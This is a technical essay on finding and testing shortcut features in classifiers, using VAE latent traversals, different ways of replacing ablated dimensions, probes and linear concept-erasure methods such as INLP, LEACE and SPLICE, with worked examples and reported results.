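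The spurious dimension was always in the top three, but it came first in both rankings only for the coloured digits. This version of the digits was easier than the one described above, with five colours and 99.5% of the digits coloured by group. The lemon shortcut was newly discovered, and it arose because photos of bad lemons were mostly close-ups, while good lemons were photographed from further away.

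### Looking at what a dimension does

A rank says nothing about what a dimension means. For that, one can use a *latent traversal*, which replaces a single latent mean with a series of values t and decodes each result:

x̂(t) = D(μ_1, …, μ_{j−1}, t, μ_{j+1}, …, μ_m).

D is the decoder and m is the number of dimensions. If only the colour changes as t rises, dimension j encodes colour, at least around that image.

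In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, t covers the dimension's range in the dataset, which was −3.75 to 3.64 for the lemons' zoom level. A human judge looks at traversals of the top-ranked dimensions and decides whether each shows a core feature or a shortcut. The paper also suggests showing the judge the real images with the lowest and highest values, which is a useful safeguard because a decoder can draw details that aren't in the latent code.

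The traversal for CelebA revealed a gender shortcut that heatmaps did not make obvious. The group trained an ordinary network to predict hair colour and made heatmaps of the features that contributed most to its predictions. These highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. Gender affects the whole face, so a map of locations shows it poorly.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the heatmaps, though, because they described a classifier, whereas the traversal described a separate VAE and showed only that the dataset links gender with hair colour. All six datasets also contained a shortcut, so the results don't show how often a judge would report one in a dataset that has none.

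### Why a high score is not enough

Core features also predict the label, so a label-based score doesn't separate them from spurious ones. In the CelebA task, a dimension that encoded hair colour perfectly would have a correlation close to 1 with the label and would rank above gender. Automatically removing the top dimension would then remove the feature the classifier is supposed to use.

SITAR assumes that spurious dimensions correlate with the label more strongly than core ones do. The coloured digits satisfy this by design, with correlations of 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for shape class. If colour agreed with the label in only 70% of the training images, its correlation would be 0.4, below that of shape class.

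*Shortcut Invariance* includes that case, and SITAR still beat an ordinary network on the shifted test, by 70.2% to 66.7%. This is probably because no single dimension tracks the shape class. The digits 5 to 9 have no visual property in common that the others lack, so training a VAE doesn't favour giving them a dimension of their own. Colour is simple enough to fit in one dimension, so it would get a high score whether or not it was spurious. I expect much worse results where the core feature is just as simple.

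The score can also fail to distinguish a dimension that mixes colour and shape from one that encodes only colour. In the original coloured digits, a dimension that weighted colour and shape class equally would have a correlation of 0.78 with the label, almost the same as the 0.80 for colour alone. Only a traversal or a colour flip combined with a change of digit would show the difference.

Deciding which feature is spurious therefore requires information from outside the dataset, which the human judge supplies. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gets this information from a pretrained model instead. It assumes that the spurious feature and the task are independent in the broad pretraining data, so the model would not predict their correlation in the new data. This could work for a hospital tag, but it is less promising for gender and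 hair colour, which are probably correlated in most large photo collections too.

### When a feature has no dimension of its own

All four methods are easiest to interpret when the code is *disentangled*, meaning that each latent dimension responds to only one factor, such as colour or stroke thickness. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that training on images alone can't guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions.

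A small example shows why. Suppose a model has two independent, standard normal latent dimensions, c for colour shade and w for stroke thickness. Now define

a = (c + w)/√2 and b = (c − w)/√2.

The variables a and b are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder can recover c and w from them. A model that uses a and b can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies, although each of its dimensions affects both colour and thickness. The theorem extends this to any prior with a density and two or more independent dimensions, and shows that there are infinitely many such recodings in which every new dimension depends on every old one.

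The theorem does not rule out methods that make suitable assumptions about the model and the data. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs of six kinds on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The group found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

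They also found that stronger regularisation generally made the latent means more correlated with one another, although it made random draws from the code less correlated. This makes a feature harder to locate, because the measurements above all use the means.

Shortcuts make disentanglement even harder because they correlate with core features. In the coloured digits, colour and shape class match in 70% of the training images. If a VAE gave each its own independent dimension, it would generate matching pairs only half the time, so it can fit the data better by mixing the two. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for continuous factors. When the factors are correlated and the prior's dimensions are independent, a model can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled.

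They confirmed the problem in a study of 4,260 models, though its severity varied across datasets. In one set of images of 3D objects, they correlated object size with viewing angle. With the strongest correlation, the pair had an entanglement score of 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. In two other datasets, the gap was much smaller (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16). Typically, one latent dimension changed both factors together, following their correlation in the data, and a second encoded departures from that correlation.

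A similar mixture appeared in the COVID-19 X-rays, where the traversal that moved the patient could also change how the lungs looked. A judge can still spot a shortcut in such a traversal, but replacing the traversed dimension with noise would also remove some of the core feature and might leave part of the shortcut in other dimensions.

A few labels can help. Träuble and colleagues used 100 images labelled for both size and angle to fit a linear regression that recovered the two factors from the mixed dimensions, reducing the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked even better and often gave perfect disentanglement scores. Such pairs are easy to make when the shortcut is something one can edit, such as colour.

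A more recent theorem, in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026), gives conditions under which correlated factors can be recovered without any labels. Small changes in different factors must alter the image in perpendicular directions, and every combination of factor values must be possible. The factors must also be continuous, and there are some further technical conditions. A tag in the corner and a shadow on the lung change different pixels, so they would meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet. The coloured digits include every combination of colour and shape class, but the blue-patch photos include no dark-haired people with patches, so they fail it. A dataset in which the tag always matches the diagnosis also fails.

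Simon and colleagues also explain why VAEs often disentangle better than you might expect from the earlier theorem. The encoder adds noise to each latent dimension separately, which favours codes whose dimensions have perpendicular effects on the image. When they replaced this noise with a more flexible kind, the average disentanglement score on a set of 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

### How strongly to weight the prior

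The multiplier β controls how much a VAE pays for storing information, and two of the papers seem to disagree about it. Yang and colleagues trained Chroma-VAE on the coloured digits with different values and measured the accuracy of the z2 classifier:

| β | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

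A large β did harm, and a small one made little difference. In *Shortcut Invariance*, by contrast, SITAR failed when β was small, scoring about 10% on the shifted test, the same as a classifier that follows colour alone. Accuracy rose towards the 75% limit from β = 1 upwards.

SITAR failed below 1 and Chroma-VAE deteriorated clearly only at 5 and above, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The two also failed in different ways.

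As β increased, the classifier's scores on the ordinary and shifted tests fell together until they reached chance, which suggests that z2 had lost its information about the digit. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger β can't disentangle colour from digit because both correlate with the label. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the table well, because if colour had leaked into z2, the classifier should have done better on the ordinary test than on the shifted one.

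In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) describe how such a loss happens. They trained a simplified model on images of small white shapes and gradually raised how much information its code could hold. The model first stored the shape's position, then its size, and only later its type and rotation. Raising β reduces how much information the code holds, so the details that matter least for the reconstruction should disappear first.

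In Chroma-VAE, raising β should affect z2 most. Storing a yes-or-no fact adds about 16 to the loss at β = 10, compared with 1.6 at β = 1, and in z2 only a better reconstruction can offset that.

SITAR fails at low β for a different reason. A low β puts only a small penalty on information stored in the latent dimensions, so training does little to keep a feature in one place. Burgess and colleagues trained models on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. In SITAR, a low β likewise spread the label correlation over many dimensions, so the added noise no longer singled out colour. Chroma-VAE can still work with such spreading as long as it stays within z1.

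Values of β don't carry over from one model to another. A program that sums the reconstruction error over all pixels gives it far more weight than one that averages it, so the same β can be strong in one and weak in the other. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* states that values which are too low or too high both produce entangled codes. It uses the highest β at which every dimension still varied about as much as the prior, which gave values from 1.25 for speech to 10 for CelebA. This rule needs no labels, but it doesn't test whether the suspected feature has a dimension to itself. If the feature can be edited, repeating the flip measurement at several values of β would test that directly.

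## What should replace the latent dimensions that are removed?

Removing a latent dimension means overwriting it, because the decoder and the classifier head need a number in every position of the code. Yang and colleagues used standard normal noise for their partial reconstructions. Other options are zero, the dimension's average value, its value from another image, a random draw consistent with the dimensions that are kept, or the old value plus some noise. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

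### Two correlated dimensions

Suppose a code has two dimensions, z1 and z2. Across real images, each follows a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The decoder draws a hospital tag whenever z1 is above 0, and z2 has no effect on the tag.

An image with z1 = z2 = 1 has a tag. If we keep z2 and replace z1 with an independent standard normal draw, the tag appears in 50% of samples, because the draw is above 0 half the time. The tag would also appear in 50% of samples from an untagged image, which is correct because z2 doesn't control the tag.

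Now draw z1 from its distribution among real images with the same z2. For a correlation ρ this is

z1 | z2 ~ N(ρ·z2, 1 − ρ²).

At z2 = 1, the new z1 has mean 0.9 and standard deviation √0.19 ≈ 0.44, so it is above 0 with probability Φ(0.9/0.44) ≈ 98%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tag appears to survive the removal of the only dimension that controls it because z2 predicts the tag and the conditional draw puts it back.

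| Replacement for z1 | Samples with a tag | Typical change in z1 over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, which is also the mean | on the threshold | 1.00 |
| Draw from the prior | 50% | 1.41 |
| Value from a random other image | 50% | 1.41 |
| Draw conditional on z2 | 98% | 0.62 |
| Old value plus noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 98% | 0.50 |

(The last column is the root-mean-square change.)

Independent draws test whether the output depends on z1, meaning that it changes when z1 changes and z2 stays the same. Conditional draws test whether z1 adds anything that z2 doesn't already predict. That is also a reasonable question, but a shortcut can fail this second test just because it correlates with something else in the image. In the blue-patch data, 90% of blond photos had a patch. A conditional sampler that detects blond hair from z2 would therefore add a patch to about 90% of the samples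 for a blond photo, even if the original photo had none.

### The dispute over permutation importance

Statisticians have argued about the same choice for tabular data. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. This is a form of independent resampling, and Hooker and Mentch (2019) object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that it creates cases such as pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

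In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. The first five had equal weights, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, measuring importance by shuffling each feature's values ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Shuffling gave the correct order for linear regression, because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

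Hooker and Mentch suggest conditional draws, or training a new model without the feature. Both avoid impossible cases, but they also reduce the importance of correlated features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues calculated the conditional importance of the first feature in this simulation, using the true formula instead of a trained model. It was 0.1667 without correlation and 0.0332 with a correlation of 0.9, although the feature's weight in the formula was the same. With the same formula, shuffling the feature freely gives 0.1667 in both cases.

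Both numbers are correct, but only free shuffling reflects how strongly the formula uses the feature. If a hospital tag nearly always appears with one style of image, its conditional importance could be close to zero even if the classifier used only the tag.

Unrestricted shuffling can still badly distort importance scores by making the model extrapolate. In a regression on Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues found that one feature's importance fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so the 220 mostly reflects absurd predictions.

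### Codes that never occurred in training

Latent codes have this problem even when each dimension looks normal on its own. In the two-dimensional example, real codes lie close to the line z1 = z2, and the difference between z1 and z2 has a standard deviation of 0.45. If we draw z1 and z2 independently, they differ by more than three of those standard deviations about 34% of the time, compared with 0.3% for real codes. Training doesn't determine what the decoder outputs for codes that far from the line.

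A VAE's loss discourages such gaps but doesn't rule them out. It compares the code distribution of each image with the prior, and the average of this penalty splits into two parts:

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z).

Here q(z) is the mixture of the code distributions of all training images, and I(x; z) measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The prior matches the real codes only if the first part is zero. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) notes that the loss doesn't explicitly constrain the mixture, so with a powerful decoder the images' codes can form separate clusters. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (Bauer and Mnih, 2018) describes the gaps as "holes", regions that are likely under the prior but contain almost no codes from training.

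Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, measured the mismatch in trained VAEs. They compared two versions of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. The mismatch was 256.7 in the version with better reconstructions and 44.7 in the other, so good reconstructions don't guarantee that draws from the prior are safe to use.

They then decoded prior draws that were improbable under q(z). The coloured digits had thickened lines, and the photos had strong white backgrounds. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the model's likelihood bound (the ELBO) was higher for these samples than for real images, so it can't reliably filter them out.

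Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, gives a limit on how much the mismatch can distort a rate. Let a be the share of real codes with some property and b the share of prior draws with it. Then

a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

In the two-dimensional example, the right-hand side is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83. This means a property that half the real codes have could have any frequency from 5% to 95% among prior draws. With a mismatch of 44.7, the limit is too loose to be useful in practice.

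Hayashi also measured a shift in a VAE trained on handwritten digits, using two rules for sorting its latent codes into categories. One rule was fitted to the encoder and the other was based on the decoder's output. They gave the same category to 77.0% of codes from real images but only 52.5% of codes drawn from the prior.

This complicates the blue-patch experiment, where patches were rare in the samples that kept z2. They could be rare because z2 contains little about the patch, or because the z1 codes of patched photos occupy a small region that normal noise seldom reaches. Decoding many codes drawn entirely from the prior and counting the patches would help distinguish these explanations.

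One can also learn a better distribution to draw from. Bauer and Mnih trained a network to accept or reject prior draws, and it rejected about 98% of them. This overstates the share of bad codes, because the network also rejects usable codes to get their proportions right. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary VAE and then a new prior for it. This reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 48.7 to 35.9 on CelebA and from 108.6 to 76.4 on CIFAR-10.

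### Values from another image

A simpler solution is to copy z1 from another real image. All of z1 should come from the same image, because shuffling each dimension separately would break the correlations within z1.

The donor's z1 and the original z2 may still form a combination that never occurred in training, such as a dark-haired person with a blue patch. Choosing donors with the same label as the original avoids this, but then 90% of the donors for a blond photo have a patch, so most replacements leave the patch in place.

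The choice of donor X-rays determines what information resampling removes. If every donor has a tag, for example, the tag remains after resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about language models, where replacing a component's output with its mean or with its value on another input removes only information that varies across the reference inputs.

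In a VAE classifier, the head should get the donor's latent mean and the decoder should get a random draw around it, as in training. Standard normal noise can be a very poor input for the head. A dimension that the VAE doesn't use has a mean near 0 for every image, so the head was not trained on values like 1 or 2 there.

For partial reconstructions, I would replace z1 with complete z1 codes from a random set of other photos, where we know what share of the photos have the patch. If z2 doesn't influence the patch, it should appear in the same share of the reconstructions.

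### Zeros, averages and added noise

Replacing the removed dimensions with zero may not be neutral, even though zero is the mean of a VAE's prior. If the code represents a tag as +1 and its absence as −1, zero lies between the two clusters, where there may be no real images.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on one scale. (*Ablation* is the usual word for removing part of a network.) They take two inputs that differ only in the feature, and calculate

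λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the two original values, v is the replacement, and Δ is the other input's value minus this one's. At λ = 1 nothing has changed, at 0 the value is halfway, and at −1 it equals that of the other input.

If the tag is stored as ±1, replacing it with zero gives λ = 0. If only 10% of images have a tag, the mean is −0.8. Replacing a tagged image's value with the mean gives λ = −0.8, which goes 90% of the way to removing the tag. On an untagged image, the same replacement gives λ = 0.8 and changes little. Replacing with the mean therefore changes tagged images much more than untagged ones. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar problem in language models that judged statements true or false, where the mean was roughly neutral on average but not for individual pairs of statements.

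*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that using the mean also gives only one output, whereas resampling gives many, which can be averaged. The output at the mean differs from the average of the resampled outputs when the network is nonlinear. In the example above, the average of z1 is exactly on the threshold, so one image decoded from it can't show that half of the real values produce a tag.

Replacing a feature with zeros can make it look essential. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-feature classifier whose accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when one feature is set to zero, even though the other is enough to reconstruct the original data. Accuracy falls because the zeros move the points to a region where the decision boundary is somewhat arbitrary. The paper's method instead fills the gap with values drawn from the data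 and runs the result through a generator before classifying it. However, a generator that can reconstruct a missing feature from the rest can also restore a shortcut, just as the conditional draw did.

Adding noise to the old value keeps the code close to a real one, but tests the classifier only near that code. *Shortcut Invariance* trains its SITAR classifier with this kind of noise, and proves that the effect of small noise on the loss depends on the classifier's slope and curvature at that point. A classifier can be flat around an image and still change its prediction further away. At z1 = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 removes the tag in only 2% of samples, while a standard deviation of 2 removes it in 31%. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the spread of the dimension.

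### How much the choice changes the result

In language models, the choice of replacement can affect a test's result more than the part being tested. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The model still made the prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. When only those components were replaced, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven points. A partial reconstruction is closer to the first test because it may replace half or more of the latent code.

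No replacement is best everywhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked parts of the language model GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one, and checked how well the ranking identified known backup components. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when the removed parts were replaced with zeros, 0.691 with values from other inputs, 0.699 with Gaussian noise and 0.753 with means.

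Some of these differences may come from the size of the change. On average, two random values differ from each other by √2 times as much as one value differs from the mean, which is why the table above shows 1.41 and 1.00. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, saw the effect of this in an image classifier. Values from other images did significantly more damage than means in seven of its 12 blocks, and significantly less in none.

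### How many samples, and compared with what?

Suppose the tag appears in 15% of samples from tagged photos and 5% of samples from untagged ones. With 20 samples of each kind, we would expect the tag in three of the first and one of the second. But at a true rate of 15%, the tag will appear in at most one of 20 samples about 18% of the time, so 20 samples are too few.

For independent samples, the standard formula for the number needed in each group is

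n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 5% and 15%, n is 141.

The simplest way to get 141 independent samples is to draw one from each of 141 photos. If photos are scarce, one can take k draws from each, but if draws from the same photo have correlation r, the total must be 1 + (k − 1)r times as large. With ten draws per photo and r = 0.3, each group needs about 522 samples, which takes 53 photos.

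Using the same random numbers for the tagged and untagged versions of a photo can reduce the work. A draw that produces a tag regardless of the source does so in both versions, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. At best, every draw that gives a tag for the untagged version also gives one for the tagged version, so the versions differ in 10% of pairs, always in the same direction. Then 78 pairs from different photos are enough for the same 80% chance. If sharing the random numbers doesn't make the two outcomes more alike, it doesn't reduce the work.

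The random numbers should still vary from photo to photo, because one draw can be unrepresentative. Kousar and Zia estimated effects of 0.12 to 0.14 percentage points for three blocks in one model when they used a single random shuffle as the comparison. With ten shuffles, the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09.

Overwriting any part of a network can do damage just by disturbing it, so Kousar and Zia used those shuffles as a control. They compared each real replacement with a change of exactly the same size whose values they had shuffled among the channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, replacing a block with its mean lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. In another network, DeiT-Small, the real replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change, so the layer's content clearly mattered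 there.

For a latent code, the placebo can be a dimension unrelated to the tag, and it should have about the same spread as z1. If replacing z1 changes 30% of predictions and replacing the placebo changes 25%, most of the effect probably has nothing to do with the tag. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real one a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia note that shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which makes the placebo too harsh.

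## If the representation contains the feature, does the classifier use it?

Before resampling a code, it helps to know whether it contains the suspected feature at all. A probe can test this. The researcher runs images with and without a hospital tag through the network, keeps the resulting codes z fixed, and fits a model such as

p(tag | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b))),

adjusting only the weights w and the constant b. If the probe can predict the tag on new images, the code contains information about it. Accuracy on the probe's own training images means little, because a linear probe on 2,048 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 images.

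### What probe accuracy means

A probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the tag. In the toy classifier from the first section, hair colour alone predicts the stamp in 82% of photos, so a probe could score 82% on a code that records hair colour but not the stamp.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for a spurious feature can also use the core feature, even when it doesn't need to. In their setting, the code stores the two features in separate dimensions, and the spurious dimensions alone allow perfect accuracy. The probe still puts weight on the core feature if that feature helps with the examples nearest the decision boundary, because this widens the gap between the two groups.

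A partial remedy is to fit and test the probe on images that all have the same label, with equal numbers of tagged and untagged ones. In the toy example, hair colour would then predict the stamp only 50% of the time. But this requires images in which the feature and the label disagree, and those are often scarce.

Even an ideal probe tests only the encoder, since it doesn't involve the classifier head. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT, a language model that predicts words, encoded a feature that its output layer didn't depend on. A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. When they erased this information from the last layer, word prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The model may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

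### Used by the classifier but missing from the picture

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a classifier can't be using a feature because it doesn't appear in reconstructions. A VAE can leave out a feature because it is very small. *Shortcut Invariance* trains VAEs on 64×64 colour images with squared error as the reconstruction loss and β = 2. Suppose half the images have a tag that changes four pixels by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without information about the tag, the decoder does best by always drawing it at half strength, which adds 12 × 0.25² = 0.75 to the squared error. Storing the tag as in the earlier calculation would add 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 to the divergence term, so a VAE trained without labels would leave the tag out.

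A label loss changes this. If the tag agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time, knowing it lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.33 per image. With a multiplier λ of 100, that lowers the total loss by about 37, so the tag goes into the code and the head can use it. Drawing the tag still lowers the squared error by at most 0.75. If the average squared error is 0.01 per colour value, the total is about 123 per image, so training puts little pressure on the decoder to learn those four pixels, and a person looking at the reconstruction might not notice them anyway.

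This is only a calculation, but the JPEG traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are real features that affect a network and that people can't see. A probe could detect such a feature if someone knew which images had it.

### Resampling at the classifier head

To test use directly, one can skip the decoder and pass the altered code straight to the head. Let S be the suspected dimensions, R the rest, and f the head's output. The average change is

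Δ = average over x and z̃_S of |f(μ_S(x), μ_R(x)) − f(z̃_S, μ_R(x))|,

where z̃_S is a replacement for the suspected dimensions, drawn in one of the ways described in the last section. The absolute value matters because increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out. A four-pixel tag causes no difficulty here, since nothing has to draw it.

As the toy classifier showed, the result depends on which output f stands for. If the replacement stamp values come from random photos, weights (1, 0.5) give a Δ of 0.5 for the score but change no labels, while weights (0.5, 1) give a Δ of 1 and change half the labels. When the model is confident, a large change in the log-odds can have little effect on the probability. For example, if the log-odds fall from 8 to 5, the probability only falls from 99.97% to 99.33%. Because Δ is an average, it can also be small when there is a serious problem in a few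 cases. If the tag changes the probability by 0.6 in 5% of images and has no effect on the others, Δ is only 0.03.

Resampling also replaces everything else that the suspected dimensions contain. If one of them encodes both the tag and a shadow on the lung, a large Δ doesn't show which of the two the head uses. Erasure methods are meant to avoid this by removing a feature instead of a set of dimensions.

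### Erasing the feature

Elazar and colleagues call their test *amnesic probing*. They used an erasure method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. For a probe with a unit weight vector w, this replaces z with z − (w·z)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the commonest answer.
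4. Pass the result to the rest of the network and measure how its behaviour changes.

They added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to check that the drop in performance comes from losing this feature and not just from losing dimensions. The second gives the erased feature back to the network as an extra input and fine-tunes the output layer. If performance recovers, losing that feature is enough to explain the drop.

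They tested six grammatical and other properties of words. BERT's accuracy before erasure was about 94% throughout.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
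| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage from erasure. However, the rows rank in exactly the same order by number of directions removed as by damage. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves the output layer only 30. The random control accounts for most of the damage in the first row but little of it in the third.

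In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests and compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection removes the directions that join the average code of each class to the average of the others. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes all linear information about the feature while changing the codes as little as possible. Each method removed only 12 to 45 directions, whereas INLP removed 240 to 779.

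| Erased property | INLP (random control) | Mean projection (random control) | LEACE (random control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP reduced performance less than its random control did, so those results can't show that BERT uses the property. The newer methods do support that conclusion, but with a much smaller effect. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers accuracy by 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

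### Why erasure damages other features

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain what linear erasure requires. No linear classifier can predict the feature t from the altered code Pz if the two have zero covariance:

P·Cov(z, t) = 0.

Many matrices P satisfy this. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change, ‖Pz − z‖².

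In the toy code, hair colour c and the stamp s have a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the stamp with LEACE turns (c, s) into (c − 0.64s, 0). LEACE has to change the hair dimension too because hair colour predicts the stamp. A head that reads only the hair dimension didn't use the stamp before the edit, but it now gives a blond photo a score of 0.36 with the stamp and 1.64 without it. Setting only the stamp dimension to zero wouldn't change this head's scores, but a probe could still predict the stamp from hair colour. When the core and spurious features are correlated, an edit can't both prevent a probe from predicting the spurious feature and keep the core feature intact.

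Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained text classifiers. They trained classifiers on data in which a spurious feature never varied, so the classifiers did not use it, and then applied INLP to remove the feature. This should have changed nothing, but whenever the feature and the label were correlated in the data given to INLP, the accuracy of a classifier for contradictions between sentences fell to chance, and that of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that all three used the feature.

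Stopping early didn't solve this. In a synthetic task where the spurious feature was sentence length, which agreed with the label 80% of the time, accuracy started to drop after a few rounds of INLP. By then, the erasure had already made the classifier sensitive to length, which it hadn't been before. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points.

Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, adds a second condition, P·Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y), which preserves the code's covariance with the label y. They prove that if someone retrains a linear head without regularisation after the erasure, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions, so the added condition makes no difference. But the choice of projection matters when testing an existing classifier, because its head has to stay frozen.

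In one experiment, they erased gender stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured how much each kind of cue raised the odds of "he" over "she". All three erasure methods cut the effect of stereotypes from a factor of 3.6 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The factor for factual gender, originally 15.7, fell to 5.9 with a simple orthogonal projection and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE. So the model seemed to use factual gender less or more depending on the erasure method.

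The angle between two features limits any linear method. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that if two features have unit directions with cosine ρ, a linear map that deletes one and leaves the other unchanged must amplify some codes by at least

1/√(1 − ρ²).

That is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99. If the features lie on the same line, no such map exists. In 30 small autoencoders where two features pointed in opposite directions, erasing one with LEACE raised the reconstruction error of the other from 0.020 to 0.044.

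Linear methods can also leave nonlinear traces of the feature, as Kim and colleagues found with patients' sex. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that removes these too, but the feature becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so more thorough erasure risks more damage to the other information in the representation. If the classifier's head is a single linear layer, linear erasure just before it is enough to make the average score the same for inputs with and without the feature.

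### Switching the feature instead of erasing it

A code without any information about the tag may resemble no real image. An alternative is to change the code of a tagged image into that of an untagged one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches. They trained separate validation probes, which the interventions didn't use, and scored two things:

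- **Completeness**, C: how close the probe's prediction for the target feature is to the intended result. For a switch it is 1 − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between the predicted and intended probabilities.
- **Selectivity**, S: how little the probe's prediction for another feature changes, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

They combined the two scores as R = 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. High selectivity alone is not enough, because an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity.

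The test was whether BERT chose a singular or plural verb. The target was the subject's grammatical number, and the feature to protect was the grammatical number of another noun just before the verb.

| Method (last layer) | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear switch) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear switch) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
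| RLACE (erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the code across their decision boundaries. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear switches were more reliable than AlterRep, so the ranking doesn't hold in every layer.

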